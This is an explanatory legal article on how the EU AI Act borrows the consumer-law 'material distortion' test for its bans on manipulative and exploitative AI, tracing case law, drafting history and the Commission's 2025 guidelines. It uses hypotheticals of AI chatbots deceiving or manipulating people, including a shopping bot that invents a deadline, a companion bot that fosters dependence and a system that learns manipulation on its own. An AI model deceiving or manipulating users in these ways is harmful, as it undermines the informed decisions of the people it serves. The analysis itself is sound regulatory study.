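# "Material distortion of behaviour": the consumer-law test in the EU AI Act's bans on manipulation

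## What does "material distortion" mean in EU consumer law?

Material distortion is a test in European Union consumer law for deciding when a trader's influence over a customer becomes unlawful. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, borrows this test. Its bans on AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities depend on whether the system materially distorts behaviour. The test is about twenty years old, and its leading cases concern a discounted laptop, a television subscription and a bank loan.

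The term "material distortion" comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, which governs how businesses advertise to, sell to and otherwise deal with consumers. EU member states must write a directive's rules into national law. National authorities and courts apply those rules, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (the Court of Justice) answers their questions about what the EU text means.

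### The definition

Under Article 2(e), a trader materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour by using a commercial practice to "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed ...". The impairment must cause the consumer to take "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise".

The practice can be almost anything a trader does or fails to do in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product. An advertisement counts, and so does the way a bank clerk lays out papers for signature.

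Distortion differs from ordinary marketing because it impairs consumers' ability to decide. Nearly all advertising aims to change what people buy, and the UCPD does not prohibit most of it. Recital 6 (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) gives product placement, brand differentiation and incentives as examples of practices that may legitimately influence consumers without impairing that ability. A free toaster may persuade someone to open a bank account, but the customer still knows what the account costs. The impairment must also be appreciable, so a trivial one does not count.

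To decide whether a practice changes a consumer's decision, a court has to compare what the consumer did, or would probably do, with what the same consumer would have done without the practice. A false claim does not distort the behaviour of someone who reads it but would have bought the product anyway. Transactional decisions include whether to buy, how and on what terms, whether to pay, whether to keep or get rid of the product, and whether to use a contractual right. Doing nothing counts too, so a subscriber who gives up on cancelling has taken a transactional decision.

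Harm is missing from the definition. The consumer may have paid a fair price for a decent product and still have a distorted decision behind the purchase. Article 11(2) goes further and requires member states to let courts or authorities stop an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, and without proof that the trader acted intentionally or negligently. (The AI Act's bans, by contrast, do require significant harm.)

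Later amendments to the UCPD added definitions for online marketplaces and environmental claims, and broadened the definition of "product" to include digital services and digital content. But the consolidated text of September 2026 still has the 2005 wording on material distortion and transactional decisions.

### Where the test sits in the directive

An authority can find a practice unfair under the UCPD in four ways, which differ in how much it must show about the practice's effect on consumers.

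| Route | What the trader did | Effect on the consumer |
|---|---|---|
| General clause, Article 5(2) | Fell short of professional diligence | Material distortion, actual or likely |
| Misleading practices, Articles 6 and 7 | Deceived consumers or withheld material information | A changed transactional decision, actual or likely |
| Aggressive practices, Articles 8 and 9 | Used harassment, coercion or undue influence | Significantly impaired freedom of choice and a changed transactional decision, actual or likely |
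| Blacklist, Annex I | Did one of the listed things | None to prove |

Only the general clause uses the full phrase. It also requires that the practice breach professional diligence, which is the skill and care one may reasonably expect of a trader, judged by honest market practice or good faith in that line of business. An authority relying on the general clause therefore has to show both that the practice fell below this standard and that it had a distorting effect.

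The articles on misleading and aggressive practices keep the second half of the definition, a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken, but replace the first half with something more specific. Article 6, on misleading actions, covers false information and presentation that deceives even if every fact in it is correct. Article 7 covers material information that the trader omits, hides or gives too late. Article 8 covers pressure, including undue influence. A trader exerts undue influence by exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists factors to consider, including timing, persistence and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to cloud the consumer's judgement.

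Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as giving customers the impression that they cannot leave the premises until they sign, telling them that the seller's job is at risk if they don't buy, and urging children directly to buy an advertised product. An authority does not have to show distortion for these practices. Only a revision of the directive can add to the list, and any other practice needs a case-by-case assessment.

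### The average consumer

A notice that fools one consumer may not fool another. The UCPD therefore measures the effect on a hypothetical average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect".

The concept of the average consumer is older than the UCPD. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace it to the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, in which the Court of Justice preferred giving consumers information to prohibiting commercial practices. A law that relies on labels has to assume that consumers read them. The Court set out the usual definition in *Gut Springenheide* (C-210/96), a 1998 judgment in a German dispute over egg labelling. The EU legislature later copied that definition into recital 18 of the UCPD, adding that courts should take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account.

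Recital 18 also states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". A judge does not have to find out what percentage of shoppers misread a label, and no fixed percentage decides the case. National courts and authorities use their own judgement, guided by the case law, to determine how the average consumer would typically react. *The Average Consumer, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the Cognitive Revolution* (Incardona and Poncibò, 2007) explains that, under *Gut Springenheide*, a national court may still use a consumer poll or an expert's report, under its own national rules, when it has particular difficulty deciding whether a statement misleads.

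The benchmark is objective in that the actual customer's knowledge does not matter. A complainant can't win by showing that they were unusually gullible, and a trader can't defend itself by showing that the complainant was an expert.

Two rules adjust the benchmark for particular groups. When a trader directs a practice at a group, such as children, Article 5(2) makes the average member of that group the benchmark. Article 5(3) can apply even to a practice aimed at everyone. It covers practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this effect, the court assesses the practice from the viewpoint of the group's average member. Exaggerated advertising claims not meant to be taken literally remain lawful.

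The general benchmark gives no protection against practices that would fool only a very credulous consumer, yet credulity is one of the three grounds of vulnerability. These rules are compatible only because Article 5(3) requires an identifiable group and a foreseeable effect, so it does not cover a single gullible customer. The scope of the three grounds is also open to argument. According to the chapter *AI and Consumer Protection* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, treats them as indicative in its guidance and vulnerability as dependent on the situation.

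### Likely effects and minor decisions

A court can find material distortion without evidence that the practice changed any consumer's decision. The general clause covers a practice that "is likely to" distort behaviour, the articles on misleading and aggressive practices have equivalent wording, and authorities can prohibit an imminent practice before anyone has encountered it. In *Canal Digital Danmark* (C-611/14), decided in 2016, a Danish company had advertised television subscriptions with a prominent monthly charge and a much less conspicuous additional charge every six months. The Court of Justice asked whether splitting the price in this way was likely to give the average consumer the mistaken impression of a good offer, and so lead to a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken.

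The transactional decision can be a minor one. In *Trento Sviluppo* (C-281/12, 2013), an Italian supermarket had advertised a laptop at a reduced price, but a customer who went to buy one found that the shop had none. Because the customer had bought nothing, it was unclear whether they had made a transactional decision. The Court of Justice held that the term also covers decisions directly related to a purchase, in particular the decision to enter the shop, so the test can apply well before the consumer pays for anything.

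The threshold for what counts as a decision is low, but the same judgment contains a limit, which Hinrichs and De Hert point out. False information makes a practice misleading under the UCPD only if it is also likely to cause the consumer to take a different decision.

### Compass Banca: do cognitive biases count?

None of these cases settled how rational the average consumer is supposed to be. Critics had long complained that "observant and circumspect" described the idealised consumer of economics textbooks better than it described real people. In 2022 an Italian court asked the Court of Justice about this directly, in a dispute about bank loans.

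Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered insurance alongside personal loans between January 2015 and July 2018. The policies covered personal events such as ill health, which had no necessary connection with the loan, although illness could make it harder to repay. The insurance was optional, but the bank presented the two offers together and customers signed both contracts at the same time.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation in September 2018. It believed that the presentation led borrowers to see the loan and the policy as inseparable, and it wanted seven days between the two signatures. The bank called this disproportionate, and also unfair because its competitors faced no such rule. It offered instead to contact customers a week after signing, ask whether they still wanted the insurance and pay the premium for that week.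 The AGCM rejected the offer. On 27 November 2019 it found that the bank had engaged in an aggressive practice and fined it 4.7 million euros.

Compass Banca lost its first challenge in 2021 and appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. It mainly argued that the AGCM had condemned the joint sale as such, without concrete proof of aggressive conduct, and had left the bank to prove its innocence.

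In the first of its five questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the Council of State asked whether the average consumer should be understood only as *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser of classical economics, or also in the light of research on bounded rationality. That research holds that people have limited attention and memory, often decide without all the relevant information, and choose differently depending on how options are presented, an effect called framing. The answer mattered to the bank because, as Advocate General Emiliou explained in his *Opinion* of 25 April 2024, the more rational the benchmark consumer is, the less a trader can distort that consumer's behaviour merely by how it arranges an offer. (An Advocate General gives the Court an independent, non-binding view of a case.) Emiliou concluded that the average consumer is not necessarily *homo economicus*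 and that the concept is flexible enough to include, in some situations, a person of bounded rationality.

The Court of Justice gave its judgment in *Compass Banca* on 14 November 2024. It kept the traditional definition and adopted neither economic theory, but it interpreted both halves of the formula generously. "Reasonably well-informed" covers what any consumer can be presumed to know, but not the details of the particular deal, which the trader must supply. "Reasonably observant and circumspect" does not rule out cognitive biases, provided that they can affect a reasonable person strongly enough to change that person's behaviour materially. The Court cited its earlier rulings accepting that attention varies with the kind of product and that, in some sectors, ordinary consumers lack the technical knowledge to make a fully rational choice.

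However, a risk that some bias will arise does not by itself amount to material distortion. It must be "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice affects the consent of a reasonable person "to such an extent as to materially distort his or her behaviour" (official English wording, quoted in Ouyang (2024), *Who is the average consumer?*).

This standard is hard for an authority in the AGCM's position to meet. Textbook research on framing makes it plausible that borrowers misunderstood the offer, but the authority still has to connect that research to this bank's forms, timing and customers, and do so for a reasonably careful borrower.

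The Court of Justice was even stricter about when a practice counts as "aggressive". Selling a loan and an insurance policy together is not on the Annex I blacklist, so it is not automatically unfair. Presenting both offers at once, with no time for reflection, does not in itself involve pressure, even if it produces a framing bias, and without pressure there is no undue influence. However, a trader that presents two separate offers side by side may have to give extra information so that customers do not think they are linked, and failing to do so could make the practice misleading. Compass Banca said it had told customers that the insurance was separate. The Court left the Italian court to resolve that factual dispute and make the final classification of the practice.

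They also accepted that an authority can order a cooling-off period once it has found that a particular trader acted unfairly. As Ouyang explains, the authority cannot impose one in advance as a general duty, and it must choose a less intrusive measure if one would work equally well.

Hinrichs and De Hert call the ruling a "cautious update" of the benchmark. The Court of Justice had taken a realistic view of consumers before, for instance in *Teekanne*, where it accepted that pictures on a package can mislead people despite an accurate list of ingredients. But those earlier rulings concerned particular fields, such as food and trade mark law, and none dealt with biases in general. After *Compass Banca*, national courts must consider biases when assessing whether a practice is unfair. Hinrichs and De Hert also consider the threshold rather high, and they note that the judges did not respond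 to the Italian court's suggestion that the growing risk of cognitive influence calls for stronger protection. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, also welcomes the recognition of biases, but objects that the judges did not make clear which other "constraints" can impair a decision.

In practice, it is unclear what would count as establishing distortion "duly". A survey cannot decide the matter alone, because the average consumer test is not statistical. Ouyang thinks this is right, because how careful the law expects consumers to be is partly a decision about how much protection they deserve, which no experiment can settle. That argument is sound for the benchmark but helps less with causation, because whether the joint presentation changed what borrowers signed is a question of fact, and judges can get it wrong. Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to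 diverge because they lack clearer guidance. One court might want a survey showing that borrowers thought the insurance was compulsory, while another might decide from the bank's forms alone how a careful borrower would have understood them.

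## How did the test enter the AI Act, and what changed on the way?

The European Commission used the phrase "materially distort" in its first draft of the AI Act, which it published on 21 April 2021, but did not define it. The European Parliament added most of the UCPD's definition two years later. In between, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, made a significant change of its own. The Commission's draft covered only AI systems meant to distort behaviour, and the Council extended it to systems that have that effect. (Parliament and the Council can both amend a Commission proposal, and they have to agree on the final text.)

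### The Commission's draft

Point (a) of the draft Article 5(1) banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". Point (b) banned systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group of people due to their age or physical or mental disability. Both bans applied only if the system did this "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else.

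The UCPD requires neither the purpose nor the harm. But the Commission dropped the word "economic" from the UCPD's wording, so its bans covered behaviour of any kind. Recital 16 of the draft described the banned systems as "intended to distort human behaviour". It added that authorities could not presume this intention if the distortion came from factors outside the system and beyond the control of its provider or user.

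Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) report in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission gave an example of each ban in briefings. The example for point (a) was an inaudible sound in lorry cabs, at a frequency chosen by AI to keep drivers on the road for longer than is safe. The example for point (b) was a talking doll that draws a child into dangerous behaviour disguised as a game. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought these examples "border on the fantastical". Both examples concern physical danger and don't involve a sale.

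### The Council adds "objective or effect"

Slovenia, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2021, collected written comments from 18 member states and circulated a partial redraft on 29 November. The redraft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of".

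The Council's redraft appears to be the earliest draft with that phrase. It is a year and a half older than Parliament's 2023 amendments, which also contain the phrase. The phrase is easy to credit to Parliament because Parliament printed its amendments beside the Commission's original wording.

Under the new wording, an authority could rely on a system's effect on people without having to prove its developer's intent. The presidency did not list this among the main changes in its covering summary, which for the two manipulation bans mentioned only the extension of point (b) to people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. The presidency also changed "likely" harm to "reasonably likely" harm, and added to the recital that harm may accumulate over time and that the bans are "complementary" to the UCPD.

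The Council of the European Union unanimously adopted its negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), on 6 December 2022. The text still covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. However, the recital extended "subliminal" to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, for example in virtual reality. It also kept lawful medical treatment and legitimate commercial practices outside the bans.

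### Parliament adds the definition

Parliament voted on its amendments on 14 June 2023. Amendment 215 (European Parliament, *Texts adopted*, 2023) extended point (a) to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It also added the UCPD's definition of material distortion almost word for word, replacing "consumer" with "person" and omitting "transactional".

Parliament also replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm" of any kind, and extended point (a) to cover harm to groups. It extended point (b) to protect individuals as well as groups, and added "known or predicted personality traits" to the vulnerabilities. The reference to personality traits would have mattered for AI systems that build a profile of each user, but it is not in the final law.

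Negotiations began on the day of the vote and were still going on in late November. By then the prohibitions were one of the main disputes, but the Council of the European Union's preparatory note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), discussed only the other bans, such as those on biometric identification, emotion recognition and predictive policing. The definition borrowed from consumer law seems to have caused little disagreement.

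### The final wording

The Act dates from 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*). Both bans cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so they can apply to the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and to the deployer, which uses it professionally.

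Point (a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, applies when:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the objective or the effect is a material distortion of how a person or group behaves
- the distortion consists of appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
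- this causes, or is "reasonably likely" to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

Parliament's version used "likely" in the last condition, rather than the Council's "reasonably likely". The provisional agreement between the institutions apparently did too, judging by an unofficial copy, Algolia's *Article 5*. "Reasonably" was back in the text before the Act became law.

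Point (b) bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or a specific group due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Again, the system's objective or effect must be to materially distort behaviour, and the distortion must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But point (b) does not explain what material distortion is.

The list of bans has grown since then. The Council of the European Union (2026) reported that, in 2026 negotiations on amending the Act, it agreed with Parliament to prohibit AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

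### The two laws side by side

| | UCPD | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Consumers dealing with traders | Any person or group | A person or specific group with a listed vulnerability |
| Decisions covered | Transactional decisions | Decisions of any kind | Behaviour of any kind |
| Benchmark person | The average consumer, or the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group | None stated | None stated |
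| Is likely distortion enough? | Yes | Not stated; distortion must be the objective or the effect | Not stated; distortion must be the objective or the effect |
| Vulnerabilities that count | Mental or physical infirmity, age, credulity | None required | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation |
| Is harm required? | No | Yes: significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to the person, another person or a group | Yes: significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to the person or another person |

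The Act protects more people than the UCPD and covers more of their decisions, but only where the consequences are serious. It also drops credulity from the list of vulnerabilities, although a gullible adult might be an easy target for a persuasive chatbot. That adult would have to rely on point (a) or on another vulnerability on the list.

### Three puzzles in the text

Article 5 of the AI Act does not mention an average person. Parliament copied the definition in Article 2(e) of the UCPD, which refers only to "the consumer". The average consumer enters the UCPD's general test through the general clause in Article 5(2), which Parliament did not copy.

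Under a literal reading of the AI Act, the test is therefore whether the system impaired the judgement of the people it actually affected, however unusual they were. This would protect those most at risk, but a provider could not know in advance whose reactions would count. A court could instead import a benchmark from the UCPD, reasoning that the definition came from there. That would fit the Act's wording less well but make it easier for companies to know what the law requires of them.

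The omission of the general clause also explains why the AI Act does not mention likely distortion, since the UCPD's words "or is likely to" are in that clause too. In the AI Act, "reasonably likely" describes the harm, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions in the same way in *Prohibited practices*.

The difference matters if a company is about to launch an AI financial coach that it did not design to mislead anyone, but its tests suggest that many users will misunderstand the advice and lose their savings. Under the UCPD, an authority could act on the likely effect. Article 5 requires distortion to be the system's objective or its effect, and here it is neither, because the company did not intend it and nobody has used the coach yet. Yet the Act also bans placing such systems on the market, which normally happens before they affect anyone. A court could reason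 that if harm through distortion is reasonably likely, the distortion must be likely too, and that this is enough. Otherwise the ban on placing systems on the market would hardly apply to new ones unless their providers meant to distort behaviour. That argument is sensible, but to accept it the court would have to add likely effects to a test from which the legislature left them out.

Point (b) does not define "materially distorting". The usual assumption is that a phrase has the same meaning throughout an article, so the definition in point (a), which requires impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, would apply here too. But exploiting someone does not always impair that ability. For example, an AI system might identify people in desperate need of money and offer them ruinous loans with every term clearly explained. A borrower might understand the offer perfectly and accept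 it because nobody else will lend. It is hard to call this distortion under the definition in point (a). If the phrase has a wider meaning in point (b), a court could find that the system distorted the borrower's behaviour by exploiting their poverty.

The Commission proposes answers in its 2025 guidelines, including a benchmark called the "average individual", but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

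### What recital 29 adds

Recital 16 of the drafts became recital 29 of the final Act. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Recital 29 covers intention, external factors and the relationship with the UCPD, and its full text is on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page.

A provider or deployer does not need to intend significant harm for the ban to apply, as long as the harm results from the manipulative or exploitative practice. Together with "objective or effect" in the article, this means that neither the distortion nor the harm has to be deliberate. However, point (a) still contains "purposefully", which Parliament put before "manipulative or deceptive techniques". A provider could argue that its system learned a manipulative technique by itself and that nobody chose it on purpose. The recital somewhat weakens this argument, because it refers to "manipulative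 or deceptive techniques" without "purposefully".

According to the recital, it "may not be possible to assume" an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion results from factors outside the system and beyond the control of the provider or deployer. This applies only to factors that they could not reasonably foresee and so could not mitigate. The sentence is a remnant of the 2021 draft, in which the bans depended on intention. It now fits awkwardly, because an authority that relies on a system's effect does not need to assume intention. A company will probably argue that unforeseeable outside causes should excuse it in that case too. This seems fair where the system was not really the cause, but the recital does not provide for it.

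Under the final recital, the bans are "complementary" to the UCPD, and unfair commercial practices that cause consumers economic or financial harm remain prohibited whether or not they involve AI. So an authority may still use the UCPD against a manipulative sales chatbot, even if the chatbot causes too little harm for Article 5 to apply. When the Council first wrote this passage, the AI Act covered physical and psychological harm, while the UCPD covered consumers' economic losses. The final recital also counts serious damage to financial interests as significant harm, so the two laws now overlap. The word "complementary" confirms that both can apply. It supports reading their shared terms the same way, but does not require it.

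The recital also provides that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. It gives similar protection to lawful medical treatment, such as psychotherapy. Parliament had wanted an exception for approved therapeutic uses in Article 5 itself.

### The argument over harm

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the Commission's bans would add little to existing law. They described manipulation as intentionally and covertly using another person's decision-making for one's own ends by exploiting some vulnerability, whether or not this harms the victim. The UCPD already prohibited distorting economic decisions without requiring harm, so the draft's main contribution was to cover other decisions. But it covered them only where physical or psychological harm was at least likely, which greatly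 reduced the benefit.

They also criticised how the draft treated harm. Harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to count, and it can fall on a group rather than an individual. The draft also seemed to exclude distortion that arises from users' behaviour, such as discriminatory ratings on a dating app. And because the draft required intent, a vendor could sell an adaptable system and deny that it was meant to manipulate anyone.

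The final text addresses much of this criticism. It covers more than subliminal techniques, and a system can be banned for its effect without proof of intent. Point (a) includes harm to groups, and the recital recognises harm that accumulates over time. Financial harm also counts. Providers can no longer disclaim outside influences they could reasonably have foreseen, which makes it harder to blame users.

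But the legislature kept the harm requirement, and the harm must now be "significant". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had suggested looking at "reasonable person" tests instead. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses has one, which allows organisations to use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. A similar test could apply to manipulation without proof of harm.

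Their main objection therefore still applies to decisions unrelated to buying or selling. If an AI system covertly manipulates someone into changing their vote, the UCPD does not help, because voting is not a transactional decision. Article 5 does cover it, but an authority would still have to show that significant harm to some person or group had occurred or was reasonably likely.

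## How do the Commission's guidelines apply the test?

The main official interpretation of the two bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission published an approved draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. According to heise online's *AI Act in practice*, formal adoption had to wait for translations into all the EU's official languages, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates the adoption to July 2025. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), calls the guidelines non-binding. But the Commission expects national authorities to draw on them, and until there is case law, companies have little other guidance.

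### Four conditions and a causal link

Paragraph 60 of the February text divides point (a) into four conditions, all of which an authority must establish: the release or use of an AI system; a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; material distortion; and significant harm. Paragraph 61 adds a "plausible causal link" between the technique, the distortion and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, counts this link as a fifth condition.

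The harm must therefore result from someone's distorted behaviour, which excludes some very harmful systems. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission concluded that neither point (a) nor point (b) covers AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of real people or child sexual abuse material, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. In the guidelines, it had used the generation of child abuse material as an example of significant harm under point (b). The separate ban on such systems took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

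The European Commission interprets "purposefully" broadly. A technique counts as purposeful if someone designed it to undermine people's free choice, or if it objectively aims to do so (paragraph 67). The ban also covers a system that learned manipulation by itself, for instance from training data full of manipulative techniques (paragraph 69). A provider therefore can't avoid the ban by showing that nobody chose the technique.

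The Commission does not regard manipulation as purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm. It is similarly lenient about hallucinations (false statements that generative AI produces by accident), at least where the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health.

### When behaviour counts as distorted

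In paragraph 78 of the guidelines, the Commission equates "appreciable impairment" with a "substantially reduced" ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. It contrasts this with "minor or negligible impacts", so it may have meant the same threshold as the UCPD's, which also excludes trivial effects. But "substantially" suggests a higher threshold, and a company defending itself will surely rely on that word.

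Under paragraph 79, by contrast, a person making an informed decision must know the options, their risks and benefits, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". Hardly anyone who talks to a chatbot knows those effects. If a court applied this requirement literally, few users' decisions would count as informed, although the authority would still have to show that a prohibited technique was the cause.

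For the rest, the Commission turns to consumer law. In paragraph 80, it says the UCPD "may constitute a valid source of inspiration", which is weaker than saying the UCPD's case law applies. It then borrows two rules from that case law: authorities need only show that distortion is likely, and they assess this from the viewpoint of an average person.

In paragraph 81, the Commission adapts the average-consumer standard to the AI Act. When a system affects a group, the authority asks whether the technique is likely to appreciably impair the decision-making of an "average" individual within the targeted group. An authority would judge an app for teenagers, for example, by its effect on a typical teenage user. The Commission justifies this approach by saying that the Act should complement the UCPD and that authorities must apply it consistently.

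Under an exception in the same paragraph, an authority may look at specific individuals instead when the average perspective is "difficult or ineffective to assess", for example because the manipulation is highly personalised. The authority then asks whether the system is capable of undermining those people's autonomy and whether significant harm has occurred or is likely. The Commission bases this exception on the wording of point (a), which covers the behaviour of a single person as well as a group. For chatbots that write a different message to every user, individual assessment could easily become the usual approach.

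### Objective, effect and mere capability

Under paragraph 82, the provider or deployer may have the objective of distorting behaviour, and so may the system itself, "within the implicit objectives it may pursue". The European Commission relies here on the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes systems with implicit objectives. It distinguishes the objective from the "intended purpose", the use for which the provider offers the system, since a provider is unlikely to advertise its chatbot as manipulative. It does not explain how an authority would prove a system's objective, so it will often be easier to prove that the system had the effect of distorting behaviour.

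Under paragraph 84 of the Commission's guidelines, authorities need only sufficient indication that the effects are "likely or capable to materialise", even if they have not "fully materialised". Authorities assess this from the circumstances, scientific knowledge and any available information about how the system influences people in real life.

The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot. The provider built it to promote healthy habits, but it steers users into excessive exercise without rest or water. If one can reasonably expect that some users will follow this advice and suffer harm, such as a heart attack, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend such harm. The ban would not apply if the provider had taken appropriate precautions.

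This reading extends Article 5 to likely distortion, which the legislature left out of the text. The ban would then cover the financial coach that a company has tested but not yet launched, if the coach misleads users through a deceptive technique rather than by accident.

The Commission's use of "capable" is hard to reconcile with paragraph 57, where it says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the highest fines and interfere most with other people's freedoms. "Capable" is a low bar, since almost any persuasive system is capable of distorting somebody's behaviour. The Commission treats the word as a synonym for "likely" and appeals to consistency with consumer law. But it cites *Compass Banca* for the point that biases count, without adding that an authority must "duly" establish the distortion.

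The two paragraphs are compatible if the narrowness comes from the other conditions. An authority could then accept likely distortion but still require a prohibited technique, a plausible causal link and significant harm. This is probably the best reading, and under it most cases will depend on whether the harm condition is met.

### Exploiting vulnerable people

In paragraph 113 of its guidelines, the European Commission gives material distortion the same meaning in point (b) as in point (a), except that under point (b) an authority does not have to prove that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. This is because the vulnerabilities of children and other protected groups already reduce that ability, so they cannot protect themselves as adults outside these groups might. The authority still has to show that the system exploited a listed vulnerability,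 that this had the aim or effect of substantially affecting behaviour, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely.

This reasoning fits a young child or a person with an intellectual disability, but it is less convincing for a desperate borrower who fully understands a ruinous loan. The Commission writes that disadvantaged people tend to have fewer resources and lower digital literacy, and may respond to predatory offers out of "possible despair". Of these factors, only despair explains why such a borrower would need the ban. Point (b) can still cover that case on this reading.

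The Commission is fairly flexible about what counts as a specific social or economic situation. Temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status may qualify, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it (paragraph 109). An authority dealing with a companion chatbot that exploits adults' loneliness would therefore have to use point (a) and prove impaired decision-making.

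One regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confuses the two points by listing a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique among the conditions for point (b), although neither the Act nor the guidelines require one there.

### How much harm is significant?

The Act does not define significant harm. In paragraph 91 the European Commission describes it as a significant adverse impact on people's physical or psychological health or on their financial and economic interests. Paragraph 92 lists what an authority should consider:

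- how severe the harm is
- the context, and whether effects accumulate
- how many people it affects, and how intensely
- how vulnerable those people are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

The Commission derived these factors by analogy with other EU laws. It cites two Court of Justice judgments about protected natural habitats, although habitat protection has little connection to financial loss.

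Bruises and temporary discomfort will usually not count as significant harm, though the threshold is lower for children. The Commission gives examples of systems that manipulate people without causing significant harm. One is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since the health benefits outweigh the discomfort of quitting. A companion chatbot that uses human-like features to keep people engaged is also outside the ban unless it is reasonably likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. If it makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicide, it may fall under the ban.

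A system can therefore manipulate people without violating Article 5. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which examines how EU law deals with false and misleading AI output, concludes that this very likely applies to a language model that adapts its answers to what users seem to expect.

### Where lawful persuasion begins

In paragraphs 127 to 133, the Commission distinguishes manipulation, which is usually covert, from lawful persuasion, which the bans do not cover. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about what the AI system does, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves.

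For example, a company may openly analyse customers' emotions to support them better. But it manipulates a shopper if it secretly uses emotion recognition to find when they are most likely to accept a higher price. A language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if users know about them and freely agree.

The Commission also suggests that persuasion benefits both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This criterion is less helpful than openness, since an honest advertisement for an overpriced watch mainly benefits the seller. But openness does not guarantee that a practice is lawful. Point (a) also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist (paragraph 68), and the Commission accepts in a footnote that labelled deepfakes might still fall under the ban.

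A practice is more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with other laws, such as those on data protection. Personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative. A bank may consider a customer's age or economic situation when lending, if it complies with financial and consumer law and designs its AI system to protect and support vulnerable customers.

### A shopping chatbot under both laws

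Suppose an online shop uses an AI chatbot to sell an extended warranty for 15 euros. The chatbot falsely tells customers that the offer ends in ten minutes, and 100,000 people buy a warranty they would otherwise have refused.

The shop has almost certainly broken the UCPD. Annex I blacklists falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the customer, so nobody has to prove distortion. Even without the blacklist, the practice would probably meet the material distortion test, because the deadline was false, a reasonably careful shopper could have believed it, and it changed what people bought. It does not matter that each of them lost only 15 euros, or that the warranty may have been worth the price.

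The first three conditions of Article 5(1)(a) are not much harder to satisfy. The shop uses an AI system, the false deadline is a deceptive technique, and it stops customers from considering whether to wait. The shop might argue that hurrying someone over 15 euros doesn't "substantially" reduce their ability to decide, but that argument is weak if the false deadline changed the decisions of 100,000 people.

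The difficult question is whether the harm is significant. Together the customers lost 1.5 million euros, and under paragraph 92 the number of people affected is relevant. But in paragraph 91 the European Commission says that individual effects should always be "material and significant in each case", and for most people a loss of 15 euros is neither. The natural way to combine the two paragraphs is that scale can add weight to serious individual losses but cannot make many trivial losses significant. On this reading, the ban probably does not cover the chatbot.

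A court could disagree, because point (a) also covers significant harm to a group, and a group that has lost 1.5 million euros has arguably suffered it. The answer might also change if the chatbot sold the same customer a 15 euro extra every week, since cumulative effects count and 780 euros a year would matter to a poor household.

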